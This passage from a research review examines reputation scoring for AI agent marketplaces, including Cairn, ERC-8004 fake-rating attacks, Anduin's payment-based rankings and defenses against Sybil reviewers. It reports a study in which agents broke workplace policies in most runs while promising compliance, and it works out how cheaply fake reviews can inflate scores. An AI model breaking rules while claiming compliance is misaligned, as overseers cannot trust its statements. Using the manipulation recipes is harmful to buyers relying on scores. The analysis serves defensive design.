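- C's score = 0.75 × A's score

The software starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

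| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Final | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

B and C each receive 0.75 in trust, but C ends with a higher score because all of its trust comes from A, the highest-scoring agent. The full method also reserves a fixed share of trust for a few peers that the designers trust from the start. This stops a closed group from keeping all the trust.

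The shop would have trouble using these numbers. The assistant can't calculate an expected cost from C's 0.32 because it is not a success rate. As Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge, two peers with equal scores could both be excellent or both be mediocre. Because the assistant never sells, nobody rates it, and its own reviews have no weight unless the designers put it on their trusted list.

### Cairn

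*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working reputation service for AI agents built at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory. Agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and rate it afterwards from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). Each rating has a weight, such as 1 for direct use and 0.5 for an inspection. An add-on for the coding agent Claude Code can use a small AI model to write the ratings automatically.

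Cairn calculates a score in four steps:

1. It keeps two running totals, α for good results and β for bad ones, which both start at 1. Anything above 1 fades with a half-life of three days.
2. A new rating s with weight w adds w × s to α and w × (1 − s) to β.
3. The mean is α / (α + β). The amount of evidence is n = α + β − 2, and the confidence is c = n / (n + 3).
4. The published score is c × mean + (1 − c) × 0.5.

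The fourth step, called shrinkage, pulls the score of an agent with little evidence further toward 0.5. One rating of 0 moves a new agent's score only to 0.46.

| Record | Mean | Confidence | Cairn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One rating of 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| C: 3 successes out of 3, all today | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A: 95 successes out of 100, all today | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
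| A, after 30 days without a rating | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

After a month without work, A has almost the same score as an agent that nobody has ever hired. A three-day half-life may suit a data service that agents call thousands of times a day, but it is too short for a repair specialist. Even an agent with one perfect rating a day could never score above 0.72.

Chard and colleagues simulated agents that chose a peer, saw whether its answer was right, and rated it. The researchers repeated each setup 100 times, using slightly stronger shrinkage. The final scores of agents that sometimes gave wrong answers differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average.

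The researchers then added dishonest raters. Slanderers gave everyone else a 0, while colluding groups gave their own members full marks and outsiders a 0. Neither did much damage as a minority. As the slanderers approached half of the agents, the system wrongly flagged almost all the honest ones. It stopped detecting the colluding groups once they were no longer a minority. A Sybil attack can create a false majority cheaply. Xiong and colleagues found that, on Ethereum, removing suspected fake feedback lowered the median ERC-8004 score by 15.9 points among agents that offered a service and had other feedback.

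The way agents chose whom to hire also affected how well the scores identified the simulation's bad agents, which always gave wrong answers. Chard and colleagues measured this with F1, which is 1 only if the system flags every bad agent and no good ones. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they favored higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they hired only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, because low-rated agents got no more work and so no more ratings. This filter still protects buyers from the agents it excludes, but an honest agent with a bad start cannot recover, and an unrated agent, whose confidence is 0, does not qualify.

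The case study covered 5,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An AI judge rated about three comments from each agent. Average ratings were above 0.65 for 73% of the agents and below 0.35 for 10%. The low ratings were mostly for low effort and self-promotion. An agent's average rating had almost no relation to its "karma", the site's measure of popularity. Typical karma was 117 for agents with low ratings and 116 for those with high ones.

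A second AI judge re-rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings correlated strongly with the first judge's (0.85), though less so for comments of middling quality. The study shows that popularity is a poor substitute for reading an agent's output. We can conclude much less from it about hiring, because the agents were writing comments rather than doing jobs that a test could check.

Cairn can also suggest tools for a task by searching past reviews. In a test on its own records, the right tool was among the first five results 65% of the time. For tools with mostly bad ratings, it was 34%. An agent that finds no warning about a tool should therefore not assume the tool is safe.

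### Separate records for separate kinds of work

An agent that repairs code well may be poor at finding security holes. A single programming score can also mislead a buyer with a hard job. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did far worse on Kaddour and colleagues' tasks than on the easier ones in MarketBench.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Each card also records how strictly each job was checked. A software scan counts for less than an automated test, which counts for less than a review by an expert who tries to break the result. The paper's example is a security review of a program that controls $10 million.

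| | Established agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging jobs | 500, with 92% successful | 50, with 88% successful |
| How someone checked them | Automated tests | Not stated |
| Security jobs | 10 | 30, with 85% successful |
| How someone checked them | Automated scans | Expert review |

A score that combined all the jobs would favor the established agent. AgentReputation ignores the debugging records and chooses the newer agent, because experts have checked its security work. The established agent could still bid, but might have to deposit more money as collateral. It could also build up its security card by doing smaller jobs under expert review.

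Chishti and colleagues have not tested the framework. They rank the kinds of checks but do not say how many automated scans should count as much as one expert review, and a working system would need that ratio. Keeping separate cards also leaves less evidence on each. If A's 95 successes in 100 jobs were split evenly across five categories, each card would show 19 successes in 20 jobs, and the Beta score would drop from 0.94 to 0.91. With finer categories, most cards would be nearly empty.

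### When the model behind a name changes

An agent's operator can replace its underlying model in minutes and keep the same name, card and score, even though the score was earned with the old model. A human contractor's skill, by comparison, rarely changes overnight.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent behaves the same after its underlying model changes. They gave three open models the same persona, memories and rules, then pressed them to break workplace policies in 12 regulated fields. Gemma 4 complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3 Flash in 93.8%. Gemma's lead over each of the others was larger than the variation between repeated runs of one model, though its lead over DeepSeek was barely significant. Swapping DeepSeek and GLM made no measurable difference.

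All three models promised to follow the rules in every run, so asking an agent about its intentions would not have revealed the change. Differences this small are also hard to see in a track record. Kang and colleagues measured them over 480 runs of each model, more jobs than many providers will have completed.

A larger drop is easier to catch. Suppose a registry raises an alarm when at least three of an agent's last ten jobs have failed. If A still succeeds 95% of the time, any ten jobs have about a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm. If A's operator has switched to a model that succeeds 60% of the time, ten jobs have an 83% chance of triggering the alarm. But by the time the alarm goes off, several buyers have paid for bad patches.

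Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that each listing state which version of the system it describes, and that a new version cancel the old evidence. The proposal is conceptual, without experiments, and it depends on operators reporting changes. An operator that switches to a cheaper model to save money has an incentive not to report it. If A's operator honestly reported an upgrade, A's score would drop from 0.94 to 0.50, the same as a newcomer's. A gentler rule would count the old results at a quarter of their weight. A would then keep a score of 0.92, and new results would move it almost four times as fast.

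### Providers that fail together

Different providers may also use the same model. Their scores look like separate evidence, but the providers may fail on the same jobs. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with forecasting questions. The correlation between two agents' errors averaged 0.68 when they used the same model and 0.40 when they used different ones. For N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent agents is:

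N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten running on different models to about 2.2. Models from different companies also pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some of this agreement may only reflect the difficulty of the questions, since two unrelated models will both tend to fail on hard ones. This matters for explaining the errors, but it matters little to a buyer who needs a backup. If the shop hires two agents that each succeed 90% of the time, both fail on 1% of jobs when their failures are unrelated. Both fail on 4.6% of jobs when the correlation between their failures is 0.40, and on 7.1% when it is 0.68.

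A registry that recorded each agent's model could warn buyers about this and give a newcomer a starting score based on other agents that use the same model. But the model is only part of the system. In MarketBench, GPT-5.2 solved many more tasks once it had better tools.

### Giving newcomers a chance

If C has no record, its Beta score is 0.50 and its expected cost appears to be $12.50, compared with $5.18 for A. An assistant that always picks the lowest expected cost will never hire C, so C will never get a record. *Anduin* (2026), a proposed rating system based on payment records, has a similar gap, because a new provider has no rating for a buyer until a related buyer has used that provider.

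Kamvar and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 honest peers. When everyone chose the peer with the highest score, one peer supplied almost every file it could, and it was a different peer each time they ran the simulation. They then made the chance of choosing a peer proportional to its score and reserved 10% of choices for peers with a score of zero. The peer that had dominated now supplied about 8% of the files.

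Trying newcomers costs money. Suppose C is equally likely to be good, succeeding 95% of the time, or bad, succeeding 60% of the time. Compared with A, a good C would save the shop $1.50 per repair and a bad one would cost it an extra $5.50. The shop tries C on up to six repairs, goes back to A after the first failure, and keeps C permanently if all six succeed. It loses an average of $2.58 during the trial. Over 100 repairs, including the trial, it gains about $37 on average because it has a good chance of finding a cheaper supplier. Over ten repairs, it loses about 89 cents on average.

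Most small buyers would therefore rather wait for somebody else to try C and then read the reviews, but if they all wait, nobody tries it. A registry could pay for the first few jobs or send a small share of buyers to newcomers at a discount. Chishti and colleagues suggest demonstration tasks, low-risk first jobs or larger deposits, but don't settle which works best.

The buyer's loss grows quickly when many newcomers all claim to be excellent. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) analyzes an extreme market in which one provider is perfect, one established provider is less good, and all the rest are worthless. The buyer picks at random, favoring providers with higher claimed or observed quality. With 1,000 providers and 100 purchases, the buyer gets on average at most about 0.2% of the value the perfect provider would have given. The result does not apply to a buyer that uses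 another rule, such as requiring a cheap test before the first paid job.

Language models may also explore too little when left to decide for themselves. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents had to find the best of many candidates using a limited number of noisy measurements. Claude Opus 4.7 spent between 75% and 86% of its measurements on candidates it had already tested, depending on its instructions. Across the models and conditions, too little exploration explained at least 89% of the gap between the agents' final picks and the best candidate. The shop would do better to write a rule into the assistant's software, such as giving one job in ten to newcomers, than to leave the decision to the model.

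New agents can do well once they get some work. *Holos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which one strong agent and one weak agent joined halfway through. The strong agent soon received more work than the established ones, while the weak one's score fell quickly.

### Reputation in a simulated labor market

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a larger market, called AI-Work, to study how reputation interacts with price. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's bidding to train a skill. Clients can't see an agent's skill, only its price and its reputation for that type of job. They rank bids by this formula:

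score = reputation^0.6 × (price / budget)^−0.4

The reputation is a Beta score, except that new agents start at the recent average for that type of job and each new result halves the weight of all earlier evidence. The halving makes reputations change very fast. If the average is 0.5, an agent with a long perfect record has a reputation of 0.83, and one complete failure cuts it to 0.50. The same failure would lower A's ordinary Beta score from 0.94 to 0.93.

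Chiu and colleagues had eight language models and two simple fixed strategies compete over 100 rounds, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows five of the ten competitors.

| Agent | Market share | Average reputation (out of 5) | Winning price as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 0.73 |
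| Fixed strategy: bid on the best-paid jobs | 5.2% | 3.33 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 0.86 |

A good reputation was not enough to win work. GPT-OSS-120B and the fixed strategy had almost the same average reputation, but GPT-OSS-120B won nearly three times the market share, largely by charging less. Under the ranking formula, the fixed strategy would have needed a reputation of about 4.3 to offset its higher price. GPT-5 took second place with one of the lowest reputations in the market.

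Clients paid the full price whether the work was good or bad, so agents had little reason to improve except to protect their reputation. Tying payment to quality gave them a much stronger incentive. When Chiu and colleagues did this, agents generally trained more, and the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale. When the researchers instead showed agents earlier winning prices, the agents bid lower and trained less.

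Reputation can also concentrate the market, because one AI agent can take many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration in a separate simulation with agents that acted at random. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents receive equal shares and close to 1 when one takes nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, when agents had a separate reputation for each. Separate reputations let more agents find a specialty in which they could compete.

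Newcomers can build a reputation more easily in AI-Work than they could on a real registry. An agent takes a benchmark test when it trains or when it bids and wins nothing, and the result goes straight into its public reputation. In the main experiments, the benchmark measured skill without error. C could therefore earn a good score in AI-Work without any customers, whereas on an open registry it would need someone to run and pay for a reliable test. Chiu and colleagues also warn that clients may all come to prefer one agent with a large lead in reputation, and suggest that platforms give lower-rated agents a better chance of being matched with jobs.

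## Keeping fake identities and fake reviews out of the score

A reputation score is reliable only if the reviews are honest, and on an open registry B's operator can write reviews of B. ERC-8004 bans operators from rating their own agents, but it checks only the wallet address that sends the rating. B's operator can therefore open two hundred new wallets, put a few cents in each and use them all to rate B highly. At the typical transaction fee on Base, two hundred ratings would cost 54 cents.

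Besides the registrations, Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 feedback record on the same three blockchains. They judged the resulting scores by four conditions, and the scores met none of them. The ratings behind a score should measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest ratings should not change the score much. Each rating should come from a real interaction between the reviewer and the agent, and manipulating the score should cost more than it brings in.

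| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records without evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent past a score of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

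### Numbers on different scales

The Reputation Registry accepts almost any number, positive or negative, and lets the reviewer choose the labels that explain it. Suppose C receives a 5 for quality (out of 5), a 100 for being reachable and a 1,600 for its revenue in dollars. Software that averages all three gives C a meaningless score of 568. On Base, 764 actual ratings were above 100, and 730 of those reported an agent's revenue.

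Averaging only the ratings that share a label can still mix different scales. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings labeled "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. A buyer that finds a single rating of 5 cannot tell whether it is excellent or terrible. Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list that specifies each label's unit, permitted range and whether higher is better, with the program enforcing these rules. One offshoot of the standard already limits every rating to between 0 and 100.

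### How many fake ratings it takes

Without such a limit, a single rating can give an agent any score. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, a new rating of (n + 1) × t − n × m moves the mean to t. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its score to zero.

With a limit, the attacker needs more ratings, but not many. To raise a mean from m to t, the number of top ratings needed is

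k = n × (t − m) / (max − t)

rounded up, where max is the highest rating allowed. For an agent with a mean of 85 and a target of 90 out of 100, each fake makes up for two honest ratings:

| Honest ratings | Fakes needed | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | $0.005 | $0.11 |
| 20 | 10 | $0.03 | $0.55 |
| 100 | 50 | $0.14 | $2.75 |

Most agents are even easier to promote because they have few ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that, on each blockchain, the median agent needed one top rating to reach a score of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David separately found that 95% of agents on Ethereum up to June 2026 had no reviewers and only 35 had more than four.

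Fake ratings would be cheap for B's operator. Suppose buyers give 100 for a fix that works and 0 for one that fails, and B's first ten customers have given it a mean of 60. Seventy fake ratings of 100 would raise the mean to 95 and cost 19 cents on Base, while a single repair brings in $1.50. The operator can also attack A. If A has 100 ratings with a mean of 95, 59 fake zeros costing another 16 cents would pull its mean below 60, so the operator could roughly swap the two scores for 35 cents in total.

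Xiong and colleagues made a similar comparison with real agents. Among the agents on Base that had received a payment they could trace, the median total was $0.70, which is 259 times the median cost of manipulation. The totals are probably too low for many agents because the researchers left out payments that went to a wallet shared by several agents or passed through escrow.

Replacing the mean with the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, keeps a single absurd rating from changing the score much. If five honest ratings are 80, 84, 85, 86 and 90, adding a fake rating of a million raises the mean to more than 166,000 but the median only to 85.5.

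Using the median instead of the mean helps only a little against many ordinary-looking fakes. If ratings are capped at 100, three fakes push the mean of those five ratings past 90, and four bring the median to 90. For an agent with 100 honest ratings and a mean of 85, 100 fakes are always enough to push the median past 90. They cost 27 cents on Base, compared with 14 cents to push the mean past 90. The median can also hide differences in success rate, which the shop most needs to know. If every rating is either 100 or 0, A's 95% success rate and B's 60% both give a median of 100.

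For pass-or-fail work, it is therefore better to keep the mean and limit how much each reviewer can influence it. On Base, for example, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues recommend such a limit alongside a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

### Reviews without a purchase

A reviewer on ERC-8004 can attach a file that identifies the task or payment behind a rating, but at most 1.2% of records on any of the three blockchains had a task reference, and at most 0.6% had a payment proof.

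Reviewers might have bought something without proving it, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have used free agents or paid another way, but this is unlikely to explain nearly all of them.

On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the records with a payment proof as coordinated, the same share as among the records without one. They conclude that a declared proof doesn't show whether a review is genuine, since reviewers can enter whatever they like. Yet 669 of the 770 proofs pointed to a real payment, and 668 of those payments went into the escrow program of Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol. The published figures fit two explanations. A group of wallets may have been hiring its own agents, or the researchers' test may have flagged ordinary customers whose wallets were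 funded from the same source.

Ethereum's first draft of the standard, from August 2025, had a stricter rule. When a provider accepted a task, it had to authorize the buyer to review it. Strangers could not have rated A under that rule, so the 16-cent attack would have failed. But B's operator could have authorized its own fake buyers, and any provider could have withheld authorization from a customer who seemed likely to complain. A later draft kept the rule, with a note that it only partly reduced spam, but the live version no longer includes it.

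### Shared funding as evidence

A new wallet on these blockchains usually needs coins to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain shows where the first ones came from. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first coins to their source and flagged reviewers whose coins came from the same account. They left out cases where the coins came from a program rather than an ordinary account.

Some of the groups behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers whose coins came from the same source wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all the feedback there. They gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of those records.

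The researchers compared scores with and without the flagged ratings for agents that also had unflagged ones. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had mostly raised scores. On BNB Smart Chain they had lowered the typical score by 9 points, and on Base they had made almost no difference. The results on BNB Smart Chain and Base look more like the work of software that rates every agent it finds than a campaign to promote particular agents.

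Shared funding is evidence of coordination, not proof. A company that manages wallets for thousands of customers may fund them all from one account, and so may an exchange from which unrelated people withdraw their first coins. Ling and colleagues met the same problem in their study of x402 payments on Base and set a stricter test, which was whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group. They sorted 136.7 million payments as follows:

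| What the records show | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| The money provably went in a circle, or from a wallet to itself | 21.2% |
| Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% |
| The money reached a wallet outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% |

Ling and colleagues call only the 21.2% fictitious, because a linked group could come from a wallet company's internal bookkeeping. Similarly, the true share of fake reviewers could be lower than the share Xiong and colleagues flagged, because unrelated reviewers may use the same wallet company, or higher, because a careful attacker funds each wallet from a different source. A buyer that wants more certainty can look for a second sign, such as wallets that become inactive after their ratings or that rate the same agents in the same order.

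### Whether the standard is to blame

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, makes feedback public in a common format but does not promise a trustworthy score. It relies on others to build systems that rate the reviewers and filter out the bad ones. The standard warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks. In the live version, a program that requests an average must name the reviewers to include.

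Xiong and colleagues accept that this was the intention. But they reply that the systems for rating reviewers have not yet appeared, that filtering by label fails because labels have no fixed scale, and that anyone who computes a better score still has to start from the same feedback. Helixa, a service for agents on Base, is one partial exception. It ignores the average and publishes its own score, but this helps only the buyers that use Helixa.

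The last part of the reply is the strongest. A formula can give suspect ratings less weight, but it cannot supply honest ones. A scoring service that discarded every flagged record on Base would have no data on 87% of the rated agents. If the flags are right, the shop's assistant should treat most of those agents as it treats C, which has no record.

### Anduin: scores from payments

In November 2026, researchers at Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, presented *Anduin*, which ranks providers by who pays whom instead of by reviews. Circle would profit from a market that runs on such payments, but the payment records are public, so the method doesn't depend on trusting the company.

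Anduin gives each buyer its own ranking. It starts with the providers that the buyer already pays, finds other buyers that pay them, and looks at which other providers those buyers use. Suppose the shop has paid a code-testing service $4 over the past 90 days. Two other buyers, X and Y, use the same service and have also hired C.

| Buyer | Paid to the testing service | Paid to C |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | $4 | nothing yet |
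| X | $8 | $8 |
| Y | $1 | $1 |

The score measures how strongly these payments connect the shop to C. It helps to picture each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid, with water running from the shop to the testing service, on to X and Y, and from them to C. The researchers tried three versions:

- In the first, all the water has to pass through the shop's own $4 pipe, so C scores 4.
- The second gives X and Y each a separate copy of the shop's pipe. X can then pass on 4 and Y can pass on 1, which makes 5.
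- The third pools the two copies into one pipe of width 8. X's pipes are wide enough to use all of it, so C scores 8.

In the first version, no provider can score more than the shop has spent, so many tie at that limit and can't be ranked against each other. The third version gives more weight to a heavy user of both services.

Suppose B's operator wants B to score 8 as well. It can create any number of fake buyers and have them pay B, which costs only transaction fees because the money comes back. But every route from the shop to B also needs a payment from a fake buyer to the testing service, and the operator does not get that money back. The paper proves that in all three versions B's score cannot exceed the total its fake buyers have paid to honest providers, however many fake buyers there are, so a score of 8 costs at least $8.

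Ordinary collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought", has no such floor. In its simplest form, it counts the buyers that the shop's providers and the candidate have in common. C has two such buyers, so three fake buyers that each make a tiny payment to the testing service and another to B would put B ahead, for about ten cents in fees.

### How Anduin performed

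The researchers collected 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from 157 days between March and August 2026. They computed rankings from the 90 days up to June 21, then checked which new provider each buyer paid next. The test covers only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because the rest did not pay an established provider that was new to them within 30 days. Those 813 buyers had an average of about 380 candidate providers each.

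The researchers then added a fake provider and calculated the cheapest way to move it up in all 813 buyers' rankings. They assumed a fee of 1.7 cents per transaction.

| Ranking rule | Buyers whose next provider it ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paying buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
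| Anduin, first version | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, second version | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, third version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The third version predicts purchases about as well as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to cheat. Ranking by number of buyers seems to make first place the hardest to fake, but only because the leader has so many buyers. Faking a place in the top 25 costs $310, and the rule is nearly useless for predicting what a buyer will choose.

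Taking first place for all 813 buyers costs $8,259, which is 20% of what they had spent in total. The protection is uneven, though, because a small shop that has spent little gets little protection from its own spending. Taking first place for the single biggest buyer, which had spent $12,612, costs $291, or 2.3% of its spending. Taking it for the top 79 costs $5,490. Adding the other 734 costs only $2,769 more, less than $4 each, which is about what A charges for one repair.

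Reaching an assistant costs much less if it reads 25 results instead of one. Getting onto all 813 lists costs $554, or 68 cents per buyer. B's operator can then rely on the persuasive wording and quick offers that already sway language models. The ranking works best for an assistant that considers only the top few providers.

Several other limits concern what the scores mean.

Anduin predicts purchases, not quality. If X paid C once, received a useless patch and never came back, the payment still counts in C's favor. In the data, 51% of buyer-provider pairs consist of a single payment. Counting the separate days on which a buyer paid would favor providers that keep their customers and would force an attacker to wait. This variant also predicted slightly better, ranking the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. The main cost comparison leaves it out because the researchers could not put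 a dollar price on waiting.

The payments may not be independent choices either. The researchers removed payments from a wallet to itself, but describe no filter for groups of linked wallets. Ling and colleagues found that such groups made most of the x402 payments they traced on Base. If one operator switched its wallets from paying one of its own services to paying another during the test, a ranking that predicted the switch would look accurate without having helped anyone choose.

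The proof also makes two assumptions that B could break. The first is that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker, so the proof covers only a provider that is entirely fake. B is a real business with real customers, and each payment from someone it has fooled can add to its score for free. The second is that the attacker controls none of the providers the shop already uses. If the shop hires B once, B's operator can send fake buyers to B and use them to recommend its other listings, paying only fees.

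The money a fake buyer pays an honest provider may also buy something its operator can use. If B's operator needs the testing service anyway, it could split its normal purchases among several wallets and earn some of its score at no extra cost.

Finally, a new buyer gets no scores because it has no payment history. The paper suggests that new buyers start with a curated list. Circle runs one itself, the Agent Marketplace, and says it checks every listing against sanctions lists and tests whether the service works (Circle, 2026). *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, an earlier proposal by Shi and Joo (2025), avoids the problem for buyers by giving some wallets a reputation in advance and passing it along their payments to the services they use. A new buyer can use that ranking immediately, but it has to trust whoever assigned the starting reputations. *AgentValve* (2026)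 applies a limit like Anduin's to the amount a buyer can safely pay. Fake identities cannot raise that amount without backing from outside their own group.

### Comparing the defenses

Anduin uses past payments, whereas most other defenses require reviewers or providers to do something extra. Those defenses differ in how much the extra step costs, what information it reveals and whom it excludes.

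| Defense | What one more fake costs | What it reveals | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Passing the identity check again under another name | The reviewer's identity, at least to the verifier | People and companies that cannot or will not pass the check |
| Payment-backed reviews | Only fees if the money comes back, the full price if it goes to a stranger | Who buys from whom | Users of free services, and buyers that pay by other means |
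| Deposits | The use of the money while it is locked up, and all of it if someone proves fraud | Little beyond the wallet and the amount | Newcomers with little capital |
| Capped influence per owner | A separate source of funds | Which wallets belong together | Honest customers whose wallets one company funds |

**Verified identity** is the only one of the four that directly limits the number of fakes. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, calls for cryptographic proof that a person has authorized an agent's transactions. Open standards for this are still missing. If each reviewer had to be a different person, such proof would make two hundred fake reviewers hard to create, but it would not ensure honest reviews, because B's operator could still ask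 twenty friends for praise.

It also makes an existing privacy problem worse. As *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out, anyone who reads the public feedback can already work out which business uses which agents, how often and with what results. A trading firm's competitors could learn a lot about its strategy that way. The paper proposes anonymous credentials, which let a reviewer prove that it is entitled to leave a review without revealing who it is.

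To tie feedback to real dealings, Xiong and colleagues recommend **payment-backed reviews**, where the registry checks that a reviewer paid the agent before reviewing it. This would exclude the zeros that B's operator gave A, unless the operator had first paid A for 59 repairs. It would do much less to stop B from praising itself, because a fake buyer's payment to B goes back to the operator who owns both. Ling and colleagues traced a group of 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the account that had funded the group. Whatever its purpose, the group lost only $6,917. At that rate, a payment to support a fake review would cost about a fiftieth of a cent.

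Fees seem to discourage fake payments. On x402, the intermediaries paid the blockchain fees, so their customers could send payments to themselves almost for free. When the largest intermediary began to charge for each payment on January 1, 2026, volume began its biggest sustained fall. Some of the largest groups wound down at about the same time, so the fee may not be the whole explanation. A requirement to pay first could also keep honest reviewers away. OB-David worries that insisting on verified dealings would further reduce the number of genuine participants, which is already small on Ethereum.

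**Deposits** have many supporters on Ethereum's developer forum. One contributor argues that if every identity needs a stake, ten thousand fakes need ten thousand times the capital. But anyone who isn't caught cheating gets the deposit back. If each reviewer has to lock up $10 for 30 days, fifty fakes tie up $500, which costs about $2 at 5% interest a year. That is 15 times the 14 cents in fees, but still less than a single job at A's price. The deposit deters fraud only if somebody can prove that a review is false, and shared funding alone is weak grounds for taking a reviewer's money.

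A deposit from the provider is easier to justify, since a failed test can show that the work was bad. The developers of AgentBond, also writing on Ethereum's forum, have a provider lock up money that goes to the customer if the job fails. They compute the provider's reputation from completed jobs, disputes and forfeited deposits. The circular payments on x402 suggest that this record can be faked, although the developers say it can't because every entry is a blockchain transaction. For example, B's operator could hire B thirty times through its own wallets, accept the work every time and never lose a deposit. The shop would still be compensated when B failed a real job, even if the score had misled the shop.

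**Capping influence per owner** costs honest reviewers nothing upfront. Xiong and colleagues propose grouping reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, limiting how much each group can contribute to the score, and extending the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's group. The shop's assistant could apply the grouping and limits without a change to the standard.

B has 80 ratings with a mean of 95, but 70 of them are fakes funded from one account. The other ten come from unconnected customers. If each source of funds counts as a single reviewer, the 70 fakes count as one rating of 100, and the mean drops to 64. B's expected cost for the original repair then rises from an apparent $2.50 to $8.77, above A's $5.00.

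B's operator can get around the cap by funding each wallet from a different source. If each source cost $1 in fees and effort to arrange, the same 70 fakes would cost $70 instead of 19 cents. That is more than B earns from 46 repairs, but it would still be worthwhile for a provider that expects hundreds of jobs. The cap could also hurt honest providers. If A's 100 customers all used the same wallet company, the assistant would count them as one reviewer, and A would look almost as new as C.

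The assistant can reduce that risk by treating shared funding as a reason to check further. It can give full weight to reviewers that have paid providers outside their group, and group reviewers together only if they share both a funding source and a second warning sign, such as identical ratings. When fewer than five or so independent reviewers remain, it should ignore the published score and send a test job or hire an agent it has used before.

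## Guarding against a well-rated agent that cheats

Suppose every review of A is honest and A really did fix 95 of 100 bugs. That record brings in larger jobs. One customer gives A the code that collects a day's revenue, and another lets it hold a budget for cloud computing. Each job raises the amount A's operator could steal at once, and A's score won't fall until after the theft. How much the operator then loses depends on how easily it can start again under another name.

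### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible when anyone can freely abandon a name with a bad reputation. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the history of a name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old cheat who has changed names.

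With permanent names, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. This rule fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick propose a convention they call "paying your dues". Veterans cooperate with each other but often cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they will soon be veterans. A veteran who cheats another veteran has to change names and be treated as a newcomer again, which cancels the gain from cheating.

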